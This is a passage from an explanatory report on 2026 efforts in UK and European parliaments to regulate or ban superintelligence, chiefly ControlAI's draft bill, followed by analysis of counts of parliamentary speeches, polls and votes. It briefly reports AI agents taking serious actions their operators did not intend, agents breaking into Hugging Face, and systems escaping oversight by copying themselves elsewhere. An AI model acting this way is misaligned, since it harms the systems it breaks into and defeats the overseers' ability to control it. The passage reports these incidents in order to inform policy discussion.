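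The resolution has little legal weight. EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026) for November does not list it in its summary of the session, though it includes geographical indications and information documents for small investors. More importantly, MEPs did not formally ask the Commission to propose a law, whereas they did so for robots in 2017.

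## September to November 2026: the British bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026 the House of Commons gave the Labour MP Alex Sobel permission to introduce a bill banning superintelligence. Pinsent Masons quotes his warning that a superintelligence built in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", under nobody's command.

The government had given him some evidence the day before, when the minister for AI told MPs in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) that AI agents had taken serious actions that their operators never intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had reported such incidents.

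### Which text Sobel presented

Pinsent Masons described the measure's criminal offences and called it the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, the title of a draft by ControlAI, the group campaigning for a ban. ControlAI released the draft on 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped to write it (ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*).

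Parliament lists the bill under a shorter title, the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, as Stan reported. TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions in House of Commons (2026)* (2026) also leaves out the word "Security".

A ten minute rule bill can go without a full text for months. According to Parliament's page for the *Hong Kong Economic and Trade Office Act 1996 (Repeal) Bill*, another private member's bill of the same session, bills at an early stage often have no published text because they are still being drafted.

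On 8 September MPs allowed Sobel to bring in a bill whose stated purpose was to ban "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", but they did not approve any of the 42 sections in ControlAI's draft. The draft is still the best guide to what he wants, because its opening matches his statement of purpose almost word for word.

### The kill switch amendment

In March, Sobel had proposed a narrower measure, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with the support of more than ten MPs from several parties. It would have let a minister order data centres in the UK to shut down in an AI emergency, as a last resort. ControlAI hoped the amendment would put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. The definition covered AI able to "autonomously compromise national security", evade human control and destabilise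 international relations.

The Commons finished its main work on the cyber security bill on 16 June. In July, Sobel encouraged the House of Lords to take up the kill switch in the autumn. This suggests that MPs had not adopted it. His article in PoliticsHome, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, made the request and acknowledged that the power had limits.

A minister could switch off a dangerous system running in Slough, but not one attacking Britain from a data centre in Virginia. The power is meant for emergencies, and by then a system that has escaped human oversight may already have copied itself elsewhere. Shutting a data centre would also cut off any hospital or bank that relies on it. These are good reasons to keep the power for extreme cases, but it could work well against an agent that is still confined to one British site.

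### How the draft defines superintelligence

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, which are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

The definition does not refer to intelligence. It would not cover a system that wrote better novels than any human, but it might cover one that could paralyse the army's communications, even if that system could do little else.

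The wording may be broader than its supporters intend. "Circumvent" is much weaker than "neutralise", since ordinary criminals circumvent the police every day. ControlAI does not say whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. The definition also lacks the word "autonomously", which was in the kill switch amendment. So a hacking model that a hostile government directs at every step could arguably count as a superintelligence if it could do serious enough damage to national security.

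### Resources, skills and accelerants

Since nobody has built a superintelligence, ControlAI also wants to regulate its "precursors", the things that might lead to one. The draft covers three kinds.

Precursor resources are measurable inputs, mainly compute, which is the capacity of specialised chips to run AI calculations. The home secretary, who would be responsible for the whole law, could require large suppliers of compute to keep a register of their customers, how much compute each one uses and, as far as the supplier knows, what for. Any supplier that suspected a customer of breaking the law would have to report it.

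Precursor skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The home secretary would have to list four of them:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful actions
- acquiring money or credit on a scale that could pay for staff and infrastructure
- designing or obtaining dangerous technologies, such as biological weapons.

A skill counts only if the system can use it "independently". It does not count if a human makes the important decisions, but it still counts if a human merely lends the system a bank account or carries out its orders.

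Developers would have to take precautions to avoid improving these skills, for instance by filtering their training data and by not rewarding a model for deceiving people. Ministers would have to explain to Parliament why each precaution should work, and review that explanation at least every six months. Regular review is sensible because training methods change quickly and a precaution written in 2026 could soon be pointless.

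Precursor accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The only one named in the draft is automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing, training and testing other AI systems.

### Offences and penalties

| Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Intentionally developing a superintelligence, or helping to develop one | Life imprisonment. For a company, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
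| Doing so recklessly | The same |
| Deploying or operating a superintelligence | The same |
| Intentionally automating AI research | The same |
| Failing to take the required precautions on precursor skills | A fine that the home secretary would set in regulations |
| Hiding information, obstructing an inspector or ignoring an emergency order | Two years in prison, a fine or both |

A person is reckless under the draft if there was a substantial risk that their work could lead to a superintelligence, and they ignored the risk or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have stopped. Two provisions make recklessness easier to prove. A court must presume a substantial risk if the work materially improved a precursor skill. If a developer broke the rules on precautions in a way connected with that risk, the breach alone is enough to show recklessness unless there is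 evidence to the contrary.

If a company committed an offence, anyone partly responsible, including managers, would also be guilty unless they could show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence for a person who deliberately worked towards superintelligence. After a conviction for developing or operating a superintelligence, the court would normally have to order the destruction of the model and the equipment used to make it.

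Inspectors could enter business premises and test AI systems themselves. If a model's skills came close to a dangerous level, the home secretary could order its developer to stop work for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule. The home secretary could give this order while the model was still in training, unlike the kill switch, which was for data centres in an emergency.

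### A company that automates its research

Suppose an AI company has a worldwide turnover of £20 billion. At its British data centre, it lets AI agents choose training experiments, run them, and use the results to plan the next round. Researchers read a weekly summary, but nobody approves the experiments beforehand.

Assume that the home secretary has made the regulations that section 6 requires. A court would then have to settle the following points:

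1. Is this automated AI research? Section 6 covers agents that design, train or test AI systems, so it is.
2. Do the agents act with "material autonomy"? They choose the designs and methods, and no human has specified or approved these before each material stage. They do.
3. Did the company mean to work this way? It set up the system deliberately, which is enough for an offence under section 14.

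Prosecutors would not have to show that a superintelligence existed or that the company was close to building one. They could also charge the company under section 7, because the draft counts automated AI research as helping to develop superintelligence.

The maximum fine is 10% of £20 billion, or £2 billion. The minimum ceiling of £18 million matters only to companies with a turnover below £180 million. If the company carries on, the court can add a daily fine of up to 5% of its average daily turnover:

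£20 billion ÷ 365 ≈ £54.8 million a day

5% of £54.8 million ≈ £2.7 million a day

Over a full year that would come to another £1 billion. The executive who ordered the project could, in theory, go to prison for life. By comparison, the EU could fine the same company at most 3% of turnover, or £600 million, for breaking its rules on general-purpose models, and those rules do not prohibit automated research.

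However, the company might be able to stay within the law cheaply by paying an employee to approve each batch of experiments before it starts. ControlAI guarded against this for precursor skills by writing that "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement does not count, but it did not include those words in the section on automated research. An employee who approved 400 experiments in a morning without understanding them might therefore be enough.

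The same section could also apply to people who pose no danger. Banks already use software that automatically tests different designs for a fraud detector and keeps the best one. The draft defines AI so broadly that it could cover such software, and it sets no minimum for computing power. A judge is very unlikely to jail a bank's data team for life, but a criminal law shouldn't rely on judges' good sense to exclude ordinary work.

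The bill also has obvious drafting mistakes. Section 18 sets the penalty for an offence under "section 14(1)", but section 14 has no subsections. Section 20, which sets the penalty for ignoring the required precautions, refers instead to a subsection on reviewing risk assessments. A committee of MPs could correct these mistakes quickly if the bill reached one.

### Judging a capability before the system exists

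No laboratory can safely test whether an AI system could defeat the armed forces, and by the time anyone knew for certain, a law against building the system would be useless. ControlAI proposes measuring simpler abilities that should appear earlier.

This works better for some abilities than for others. The AI Security Institute already measures hacking by giving models tasks of increasing length. In his September statement, Narayan reported the institute's finding that the length of tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Manipulation is much harder to measure, because nobody can ethically run an experiment in which a model tries to talk people into harming themselves.

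A developer also needs to know in advance what would be a crime. Under the draft, an improvement in a skill is "material" if someone with relevant expertise would consider it a meaningful increase. Experts may well disagree. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), notes that researchers still dispute what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The home secretary could publish numerical thresholds, but these would be only evidence of a material improvement, not proof.

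If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, as in the institute's figures, it grows more than fivefold in a year. Almost every new frontier model would then be a meaningful improvement on the last, and a court would have to presume that its developer had run a substantial risk of helping to create superintelligence. The developer could still avoid conviction by showing that it had acted reasonably, but few companies would want to train such a model in Britain.

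In practice, the draft would restrict the most capable general models now, as well as a superintelligence that may be years away. Someone who thinks the present AI race is too dangerous could defend this. But Sobel argued in Parliament and in the press for a ban on superintelligence, and MPs who support one may not realise how much current AI development the draft would affect.

### Ordinary security research

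Companies pay specialists to break into their networks and report the weak points. Whether the bill would put these specialists at risk depends on what they do with AI.

Under the bill, a hospital could use an existing model to search its own software for flaws, because this does not make the model any better at hacking. A firm could also build a tool to help a human analyst, because the tool does not work independently. But a firm that trains an agent to break into its clients' networks by itself, even with their permission, would be deliberately improving a precursor skill, which Section 7 makes a crime. The firm could not cite the benefits as a defence.

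The firm might argue that the skill covers only "unauthorised" access, and that its clients have agreed to have their defences tested. This argument would probably fail, because the agent could also access a network whose owner had not agreed.

The AI Security Institute would have a similar problem. Testers sometimes give a model extra training or better tools to find out how dangerous it could become. The draft applies to the government as well as companies, and has no exemption for the institute. Inspectors would have a clear right to test a model, but not to make it more dangerous to see what an attacker could do with it.

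Parliament could solve this with licences. It already allows research on human embryos under licence, within a strict time limit. A licensed laboratory could train hacking agents on an isolated network, under inspection and with strong protection against theft. That would be safer than ignoring defenders' need for such tools, but the regulator would need enough expertise to tell real defensive work from work falsely described as defensive.

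### A ban in one country

Section 38 limits the offences to activities in the UK. The law would still apply to a company that rented computers abroad but did a substantial part of the technical or organisational work at its laboratory in London. If the company moved the whole project to California, it would commit no offence. Britain would then lose the laboratory and be no better protected against the resulting system.

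At the Labour Party conference, Narayan argued against legislation, saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build one and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) put this claim to lawyers. John Buyers of the firm CMS said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer who trains a model on books without permission may infringe copyright, but usually faces a lawsuit from the owners rather than prosecution. A company with enough money could buy licences or pay damages. Copyright law also doesn't address the danger, since a superintelligence trained entirely on licensed books would be just as hard to control.

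The other lawyer, Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing, cited Getty Images' case against Stability AI over an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The case illustrates the weakness of both Narayan's ban and Sobel's, since neither could reach a company that trains its models abroad.

Narayan's point about infrastructure is stronger, but it partly supports Sobel. If nobody can build a superintelligence in Britain, the country would lose little by banning it. The losses would come from the rules on precursors, which would affect work that British laboratories can do today.

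Sobel presents the ban as a first step towards a treaty. The draft would oblige the government to seek a worldwide prohibition, hold an international meeting of ministers at least twice a year and report annually to Parliament. He conceded in July that his bill "may not, on its own, deliver an international agreement". A reluctant government could comply by holding the meetings without securing a treaty. The only countries the draft specifically tells ministers to work with are Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). China is covered only by a reference to other states that the minister "considers appropriate", although a worldwide ban would fail without it.

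A British ban would achieve more if the United States passed one as well. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Companies that broke the law would face what the Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* calls the "corporate death penalty". The law would apply to most of the leading developers. But Pinsent Masons thought the bill unlikely to get far, because it conflicts with the policy of the Trump administration and the Republicans, who control Congress.

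The strongest argument for acting alone is that Britain could more easily ask other countries to accept a ban if it had accepted one itself. The draft also includes a duty to prepare plans for a superintelligence built abroad and to rehearse them every six months, which would be useful even if diplomacy failed. Ministers could do this without a ban.

### The letter to Burnham

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill. They also asked him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to form "a coalition of the willing" and seek an international agreement. ControlAI published the letter, and The Guardian first reported it.

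According to Stan, the signatories included 15 former ministers, among them the Conservative Zac Goldsmith. Robin Butler, who once led the civil service, also signed, as did John McDonnell from the Labour left and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. Former ministers and officials are harder to dismiss than the average backbencher because they know what it takes to turn a proposal into law, but most of them no longer have to fund a law or defend its results.

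The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than ControlAI's longer list of supporters, who had signed a statement asking only for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. But the signatories were a small minority of the 650 MPs and several hundred peers. Signing the letter also doesn't show that someone had read the bill's two more demanding parts, the rules on precursors and the long prison sentences.

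### The government's answer

On the day Sobel introduced the bill, the government said a ban was not the "right approach", but that it was "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security (Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

Lord Goldsmith then asked what ministers were discussing with other governments about the dangers of superintelligence. Lord Wood of Anfield replied for the Foreign Office on 28 September that Britain shared information on frontier models with its partners and chaired an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. His reply, which UK Parliament published, did not mention a treaty or use the word "superintelligence". The activities he described are useful for understanding the most capable models, but Goldsmith had asked about regulating them.

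Burnham was somewhat more ambitious, telling the Labour conference that he would put AI "centre stage" at the G20 and follow this with a new global code covering its benefits and risks. His plan took up the part of the letter about the G20 but left out the ban. A code is easier to negotiate than a ban, and China and the United States both belong to the G20. But unless countries agree to inspections and penalties, a company that wants to build a superintelligence could ignore the code.

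Ministers have not said in detail what their narrower action would be, but several MPs have made suggestions. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and what rules there were for reporting such incidents. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in British regulation, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting, of controls on models that companies use internally, and of a "power to stop".

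These ideas would do more than Sobel's bill about break-ins like the summer's. The systems involved did not need to be able to defeat the army to carry them out, and a regulator that learned of an incident quickly could have told the company to stop. The committee's ideas would do less about a long race towards superintelligence, because a regulator that steps in case by case may never find the right moment to say that models are capable enough. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to Labour, so ministers will find its proposals harder to ignore than a campaign group's draft. The government's reply would normally be due by mid-January 2027.

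### 13 November

The Commons was due to consider the bill at second reading, its first full debate, on Friday 13 November. That date was uncertain, because UK Parliament warns that dates more than a week ahead may be provisional, and it had listed at least one other private member's bill for the same day.

When time runs out on a Friday, the remaining bills can advance only if nobody objects. Somebody usually does, as Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) shows. A clerk read out the title of one bill after another, somebody shouted "Object" without having to give a reason, and each bill moved to a later date. One of them, a bill against lawsuits meant to silence critics, had to wait five months for its next chance.

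Sobel's bill apparently got no debate on 13 November either. Six days later, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to open a debate on advanced AI, which he called the first on that subject ever held in the Commons chamber (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). He may have been wrong, since *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) had announced a similar debate for 26 October. But he is unlikely to have overlooked a debate on banning superintelligence the week before.

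Lake planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and for limits on what he called "runaway machine intelligence". Like the signatories of the September letter, he wanted Burnham to use the G20 presidency to seek international regulation. He had obtained the debate through the Backbench Business Committee, which gives MPs who are not ministers a chance to choose the subject of a debate. Sobel's bill would still need its own second reading regardless of the debate, and it will lapse if it has not passed by the end of the session.

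## How much attention has grown, and what explains it

British MPs had been mentioning AI for at least a decade by the time of Ben Lake's debate in November 2026. Estimates of how much attention has grown in the British and other European parliaments depend on which records researchers search, which words they search for, and whether they count every mention or only the number of speeches that contain one.

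### How many speeches mention AI

The broadest recent figures cover 33 national parliaments, 20 of them in Europe. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched about 1.5 million speeches from January 2023 to April 2026 for terms related to AI, automation and algorithms. The share of speeches with such terms rose by 60%, from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026.

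Much of the growth concerned jobs. The two political scientists used a language model to pick out the speeches that connected AI with work, and checked its choices against human coding. These speeches made up 18.0% of the AI speeches in 2023 and 33.8% in 2026. As a share of all speeches, that is:

2023: 1.06% × 18.0% ≈ 0.19%

2026: 1.70% × 33.8% ≈ 0.57%

Speeches on AI and work tripled, which accounts for about 60% of the total increase. Speeches on AI and other subjects, from medical scans to human extinction, grew only from about 0.87% to 1.13%.

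Chueri and Törnberg used only debates in the main chamber of each lower house, so their data exclude the European Parliament and the House of Lords, where most of the British debates on superintelligence took place. The data also end before MEPs debated Mythos in May 2026 and before AI agents broke into Hugging Face that summer.

*Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) used 133 European Parliament debates from 2000 to 2023 that mentioned "AI" or "artificial intelligence", with 5,019 speeches in total. The researchers chose these debates to test a method of text analysis rather than to measure growth, and a debate on farming could qualify if it mentioned AI once. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) covers 28 European parliaments, but it sorts speeches into broad policy areas such as health, and its comparison of those areas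 stops in 2022.

### Why the counts disagree

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts 710 mentions of AI in the UK Parliament from 2016 to 2024. An earlier figure from the same index, reproduced in HolonIQ's *Number of Mentions of AI in Legislative Proceedings by Country, 2016–22 (Sum)* (2023), was 1,092 from 2016 to 2022, the most of any country. The later count is about a third lower even though it covers two more years, including 2023, when Britain hosted the Bletchley summit.

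The likely reason is a change in the counting rule. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted each British remark that contained the phrase "artificial intelligence", so one member could add several mentions in a single debate. The 2025 edition counts all the mentions in one session as one, so three hours on superintelligence count the same as a passing reference. The 2021 report also excluded the abbreviation "AI", which most people now use.

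Under the newer rule, mentions in 75 countries and territories rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, more than nine times the 2016 figure. Spain had the most in 2024, with 314, followed by Ireland with 145. This count will stop rising once every session mentions AI, even if members talk about it more.

Stanford HAI also reports that countries with more mentions have generally passed more AI-related laws, with exceptions such as Belgium and Portugal. This is the closest any of these counts comes to showing that attention leads to law, but a busy legislature with good online records would have high counts of both even if neither caused the other.

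Written questions are even harder to interpret. By late 2025 British MPs were tabling more than 600 per sitting day on all subjects, over twice the long-term average, according to the Hansard Society (2026). The number of questions on AI could therefore have doubled without AI becoming any more important to MPs. A single member can also raise the count a lot. *Taylor Tabled 2025-2026*, a list of one peer's questions, includes questions about AI in air traffic control, mental health care and astronomy.

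A question about AI in the European Parliament may even express concern about too much regulation rather than about AI itself. In *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), an MEP quoted the Commission official who had led the drafting of the AI Act as saying that the regulatory bar might be too high, and asked whether the Commission agreed. A keyword search would count this question the same way as one demanding stricter rules.

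The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) avoids the problem of keywords by listing what parliaments have done, such as holding inquiries or adopting resolutions. By May 2026 it covered 68 countries. But it relies on information from the parliaments themselves, so a longer list may partly reflect better reporting.

### Catastrophic risk as a separate subject

Few researchers have separated talk of catastrophe from talk of AI in general. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* comes closest for Britain. It used ParlaMint, a collection of parliamentary debates in a common format, and found 1,025 speeches that mentioned AI between 2015 and July 2022. More than 250 of them came in 2018, when the Lords debated their select committee's report. Software sorted the sentences that mentioned AI into four groups: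 health care, data protection, Brexit and industry.

The researcher, Ajda Pretnar Žagar, then added 501 speeches from debates held between December 2022 and April 2024 that had AI in their titles. In this set, a group of sentences about the risks of AI appeared for the first time, around the date of the Bletchley summit. The method may explain part of this change, since a debate about AI is more likely to reach the subject of risk than a speech that mentions AI once. Pretnar Žagar had also fixed the number of groups in the earlier data at four, which could have hidden a smaller group. "Risk" here includes much more than loss of control.

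*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that opinion articles and similar texts in Sweden put more emphasis on short-term risks after ChatGPT appeared, while long-term risks received little attention. Academics rather than politicians led the debate.

The dates of UK parliamentary activity on superintelligence are more informative than the available totals. Between 10 December 2025 and 3 February 2026, MPs and peers pressed ministers on AI safety or superintelligence in three debates and two oral questions. Written questions had begun earlier. In July 2025 a peer asked when the government would consult on superintelligence, and Lord Vallance, then a science minister, promised a public consultation "later this year" (UK Parliament). An MP asked about regulating superintelligence in November (UK Parliament). In January 2026 Lord Clement-Jones complained that the consultation had still not appeared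 (Hansard).

Part of the rise therefore comes from members repeating a request that the government had not met. In a count of questions, these repeats would look like growing interest.

The politicians who talk about catastrophic risk also differ from those who talk about AI in general. In speeches on AI and work, Chueri and Törnberg found that the radical left described AI as a threat about nine times in ten, while conservatives, liberals and the radical right mostly described it as an opportunity. In the Lords, however, several Conservatives were among those most worried about superintelligence. An increase in speeches about jobs therefore doesn't show that concern about loss of control has grown.

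### What people tell pollsters

Large majorities of Europeans want rules for AI, but how large depends heavily on the question. In January 2025 YouGov asked 2,344 British adults about possible laws, in a poll that ControlAI had commissioned. Support was:

- 87% for making developers prove that their systems are safe before release
- 75% for prohibiting systems that can escape their environment
- 63% for prohibiting systems that can make themselves smarter or more powerful
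- 60% for prohibiting "smarter-than-human" AI.

Support among the same respondents varied by up to 27 points between questions. A safety test sounds like something makers of medicines already do, while a ban means giving something up. Even so, a clear majority, 60%, supported something close to what Alex Sobel later proposed. Support would probably have been lower if the question had mentioned a drawback, such as slower growth or fewer new medicines.

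The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used public research money to survey 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. They reported in March 2025 that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation, up from 62% two years earlier. The question presupposes that people will live with AI, so the result cannot show how many would rather stop its development.

The European Commission published a Eurobarometer survey of 26,415 people in February 2025. In it, 84% agreed that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency, and 62% viewed robots and AI at work positively. It is easy to agree with "careful management" because doing so doesn't require accepting any particular law.

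In 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries about their feelings toward AI rather than about policy. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and in Italy half were. The largest group in the median country was equally concerned and excited. These people may still want strict regulation, so this lower figure does not contradict the others.

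### New capabilities and incidents

If new capabilities and incidents explain why attention has grown, it should jump soon after each event, in many countries at once, and politicians should talk about what the new systems can do. Some of the attention in 2026 fits this pattern well. MEPs debated AI and cybersecurity twice in the weeks after Mythos appeared, and Dutch politicians began asking about escaped agents after the summer's break-ins.

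The launch of ChatGPT does not fit this explanation well. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied how European Parliament documents described AI from 2020 to 2024. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German research centre CAIS (not the Center for AI Safety), reports that the underlying narratives remained largely unchanged after the launch. MEPs continued to express confidence that politicians could govern AI and to call for coordinated rules. But within six months of the launch, they had written an article on foundation models into their version of the AI Act.

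The British debates are also difficult to explain this way, because peers debated superintelligence twice in January 2026, months before Mythos. Clement-Jones did mention an earlier event, the 2025 cyber-espionage campaign that used Claude (Hansard), and Lord Fairfax based his question on the MI5 warning. But politicians elsewhere in Europe could read the same news, so these events do not explain why Westminster in particular took up the subject.

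Sometimes parliaments create their own peaks. The British one in 2018 followed a report by a Lords committee, not a technical breakthrough.

### Public opinion

Over the longer period, voters' opinions of AI seem to have changed too little to explain by themselves why parliaments now talk about it much more. In a 2017 Eurobarometer survey, 88% of Europeans said that robots and AI needed careful management and 61% viewed them positively. Seven years later, the results for AI at work were almost the same, although the questions differed somewhat. The ten-point rise in Britain is better evidence that politicians are responding to voters, but it concerns regulation in general.

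Letters from voters also seem to have had a limited effect. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026, and lgonza and a co-author estimate that these directly won five to ten of the group's 125 supporters. The polls probably matter more as reassurance to politicians that calling for AI rules will lose them few votes. The alarm of autumn 2026 may have changed public opinion since these polls were taken.

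### Organised campaigning

If campaigners are responsible for the growth, attention should be concentrated where they work, and the politicians they brief should use similar arguments. Both are true in Britain. There is also some evidence from Canada, where one ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months and several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

ControlAI's list also seems to have grown more through steady work than because of news. Its *2025 Impact report* (2025), which mentions both Lords debates of January 2026, lists more than 110 British supporters. By 5 May there were 125, so Mythos had not yet produced a rush of signatures, though a few weeks may have been too short for one.

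lgonza and the co-author admit that they cannot tell how many supporters would have reached similar views without a briefing. They still consider ControlAI the main cause, because politicians had acknowledged the risk of extinction this strongly only in Britain. That was a reasonable inference in May. In September, however, the Dutch party leader Chris Stoffer asked about extinction after news reports on Anthropic's staff, which shows that a campaign is not always necessary.

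Campaigning also explains very little of the general rise in speeches about AI. Chueri and Törnberg found that rise across 33 parliaments, and ControlAI was not active in most of them. Most of the rise came from speeches about work.

The industry's better access to ministers may help explain why more debate in Parliament did not lead to a bill. lgonza and a co-author counted about nine industry voices for each voice from outside the industry in the technology ministry's meetings on AI, although a technology minister would meet many technology companies anyway.

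### Warnings from company heads

A warning from the head of an AI company is hard to dismiss as hostility to technology. If such warnings drive attention, we would expect politicians to quote them and act soon afterwards. Politicians do quote them. A peer cited Demis Hassabis's conditional support for a pause the week after he expressed it at Davos in January 2026 (Hansard), and Ursula von der Leyen drew on industry warnings in her speeches of 2023 and 2026.

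The longer sequence of events fits less well with the idea that executives started the debate. Company heads signed the statement on extinction risk from AI in May 2023, but the Lords did not debate a moratorium on superintelligence until more than two and a half years later. Politicians also rely on scientists who do not run these companies. In the Commons debate of December 2025, a speaker quoted Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell before citing the 2023 statement (Parallel Parliament). Executives seem to have started the debate less often than they gave a useful argument to politicians who were already worried.

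### Dependence on the United States

Fear of dependence should lead politicians to ask for European models, chips and data centres, especially after an American decision has hurt Europe. Much of what MEPs said in 2026 matches this. In May Bart Groothuis told the Parliament that Europe had "a few months at most" to build its own systems, according to Agence Europe. The MEPs who wanted a standing committee on AI warned of "structural dependence" in their June *Letter to the Conference of Presidents* (2026) and raised safety concerns in the same passage. EPRS listed resilience on AI alongside economic independence and digital sovereignty in its summary of the June session.

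Governments had been acting on this worry for years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from three in 2018. Britain has a Sovereign AI Unit with £500 million. A minister described the unit to peers shortly before one of them asked about extinction (UK Parliament).

This explanation doesn't account for the proposals to limit AI. A politician whose main fear is falling behind America has little reason to support a moratorium that would also bind European companies. Yet the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe asked states to consider one, and peers who wanted one said little about European competitors. Concern about dependence also can't explain the timing alone, since Cédric Villani warned about it in 2018.

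The five causes seem to have affected different parts of the debate. Campaigning best explains why British politicians took up superintelligence before most other politicians did. Incidents explain the timing of many debates in 2026, and fear of dependence explains much of what MEPs asked for in them. The wider growth in speeches about AI probably comes more from the spread of AI at work than from any of these five causes.

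### Why votes are a poor measure

The European Parliament's votes may avoid some of the problems of counting words, because every MEP has to choose. In the three best-known votes, support was about 80% in June 2023, 85% in March 2024 and 68% in November 2026. From these votes alone, a reader might conclude that MEPs became keener on regulating AI and then lost interest. The table adds three other votes from 2026.

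| Vote | For, against, abstaining | Share of all votes in favour | Share in favour without abstentions | What the text did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 499, 28, 93 | 80% | 95% | Set Parliament's position on the AI Act |
| March 2024 | 523, 46, 49 | 85% | 92% | Adopted the AI Act |
| March 2026 | 569, 45, 23 | 89% | 93% | Set Parliament's position on the AI Omnibus |
| June 2026 | 423, 57, 174 | 65% | 88% | Adopted the AI Omnibus |
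| 2026, AI and trade | 527, 62, 59 | 81% | 89% | Gave a non-binding opinion |
| November 2026 | 405, 133, 60 | 68% | 75% | Gave a non-binding opinion on AI and institutions |

The share in favour appears to rise between the first two votes, in 2023 and 2024, but it falls if abstentions are left out. The highest share in any vote, 89%, went to a text that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, although it also banned nudification apps. Only the votes of March 2024 and June 2026 approved the final text of a law.

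A large majority can also hide a serious disagreement. A month before the March 2026 vote, Bertuzzi (2026) reported a clear divide between left and right in the amendments to the Omnibus. Centrists and conservatives wanted to exclude all industrial uses of AI from the Act, while progressives wanted stronger enforcement and opposed most of the proposed changes. The groups then reached a compromise, and 569 MEPs voted for it.

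The resolution on trade is a useful comparison because, like the November text, it was not binding. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), its argument was that AI could speed up exports and imports, cut costs for small companies and help customs officers. It received 13 percentage points more support than the November resolution, but that gap does not measure opposition to a worldwide agreement on AI, because the November text also contained many unrelated requests.

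Many of the MEPs had also changed, because the 2024 election came between the second and third votes. Finding out whether MEPs' views on frontier models have shifted would require votes on the same question, such as whether to limit the capabilities of new models, from before and after the events of 2026. Votes on individual amendments come closer to this than votes on a whole text.
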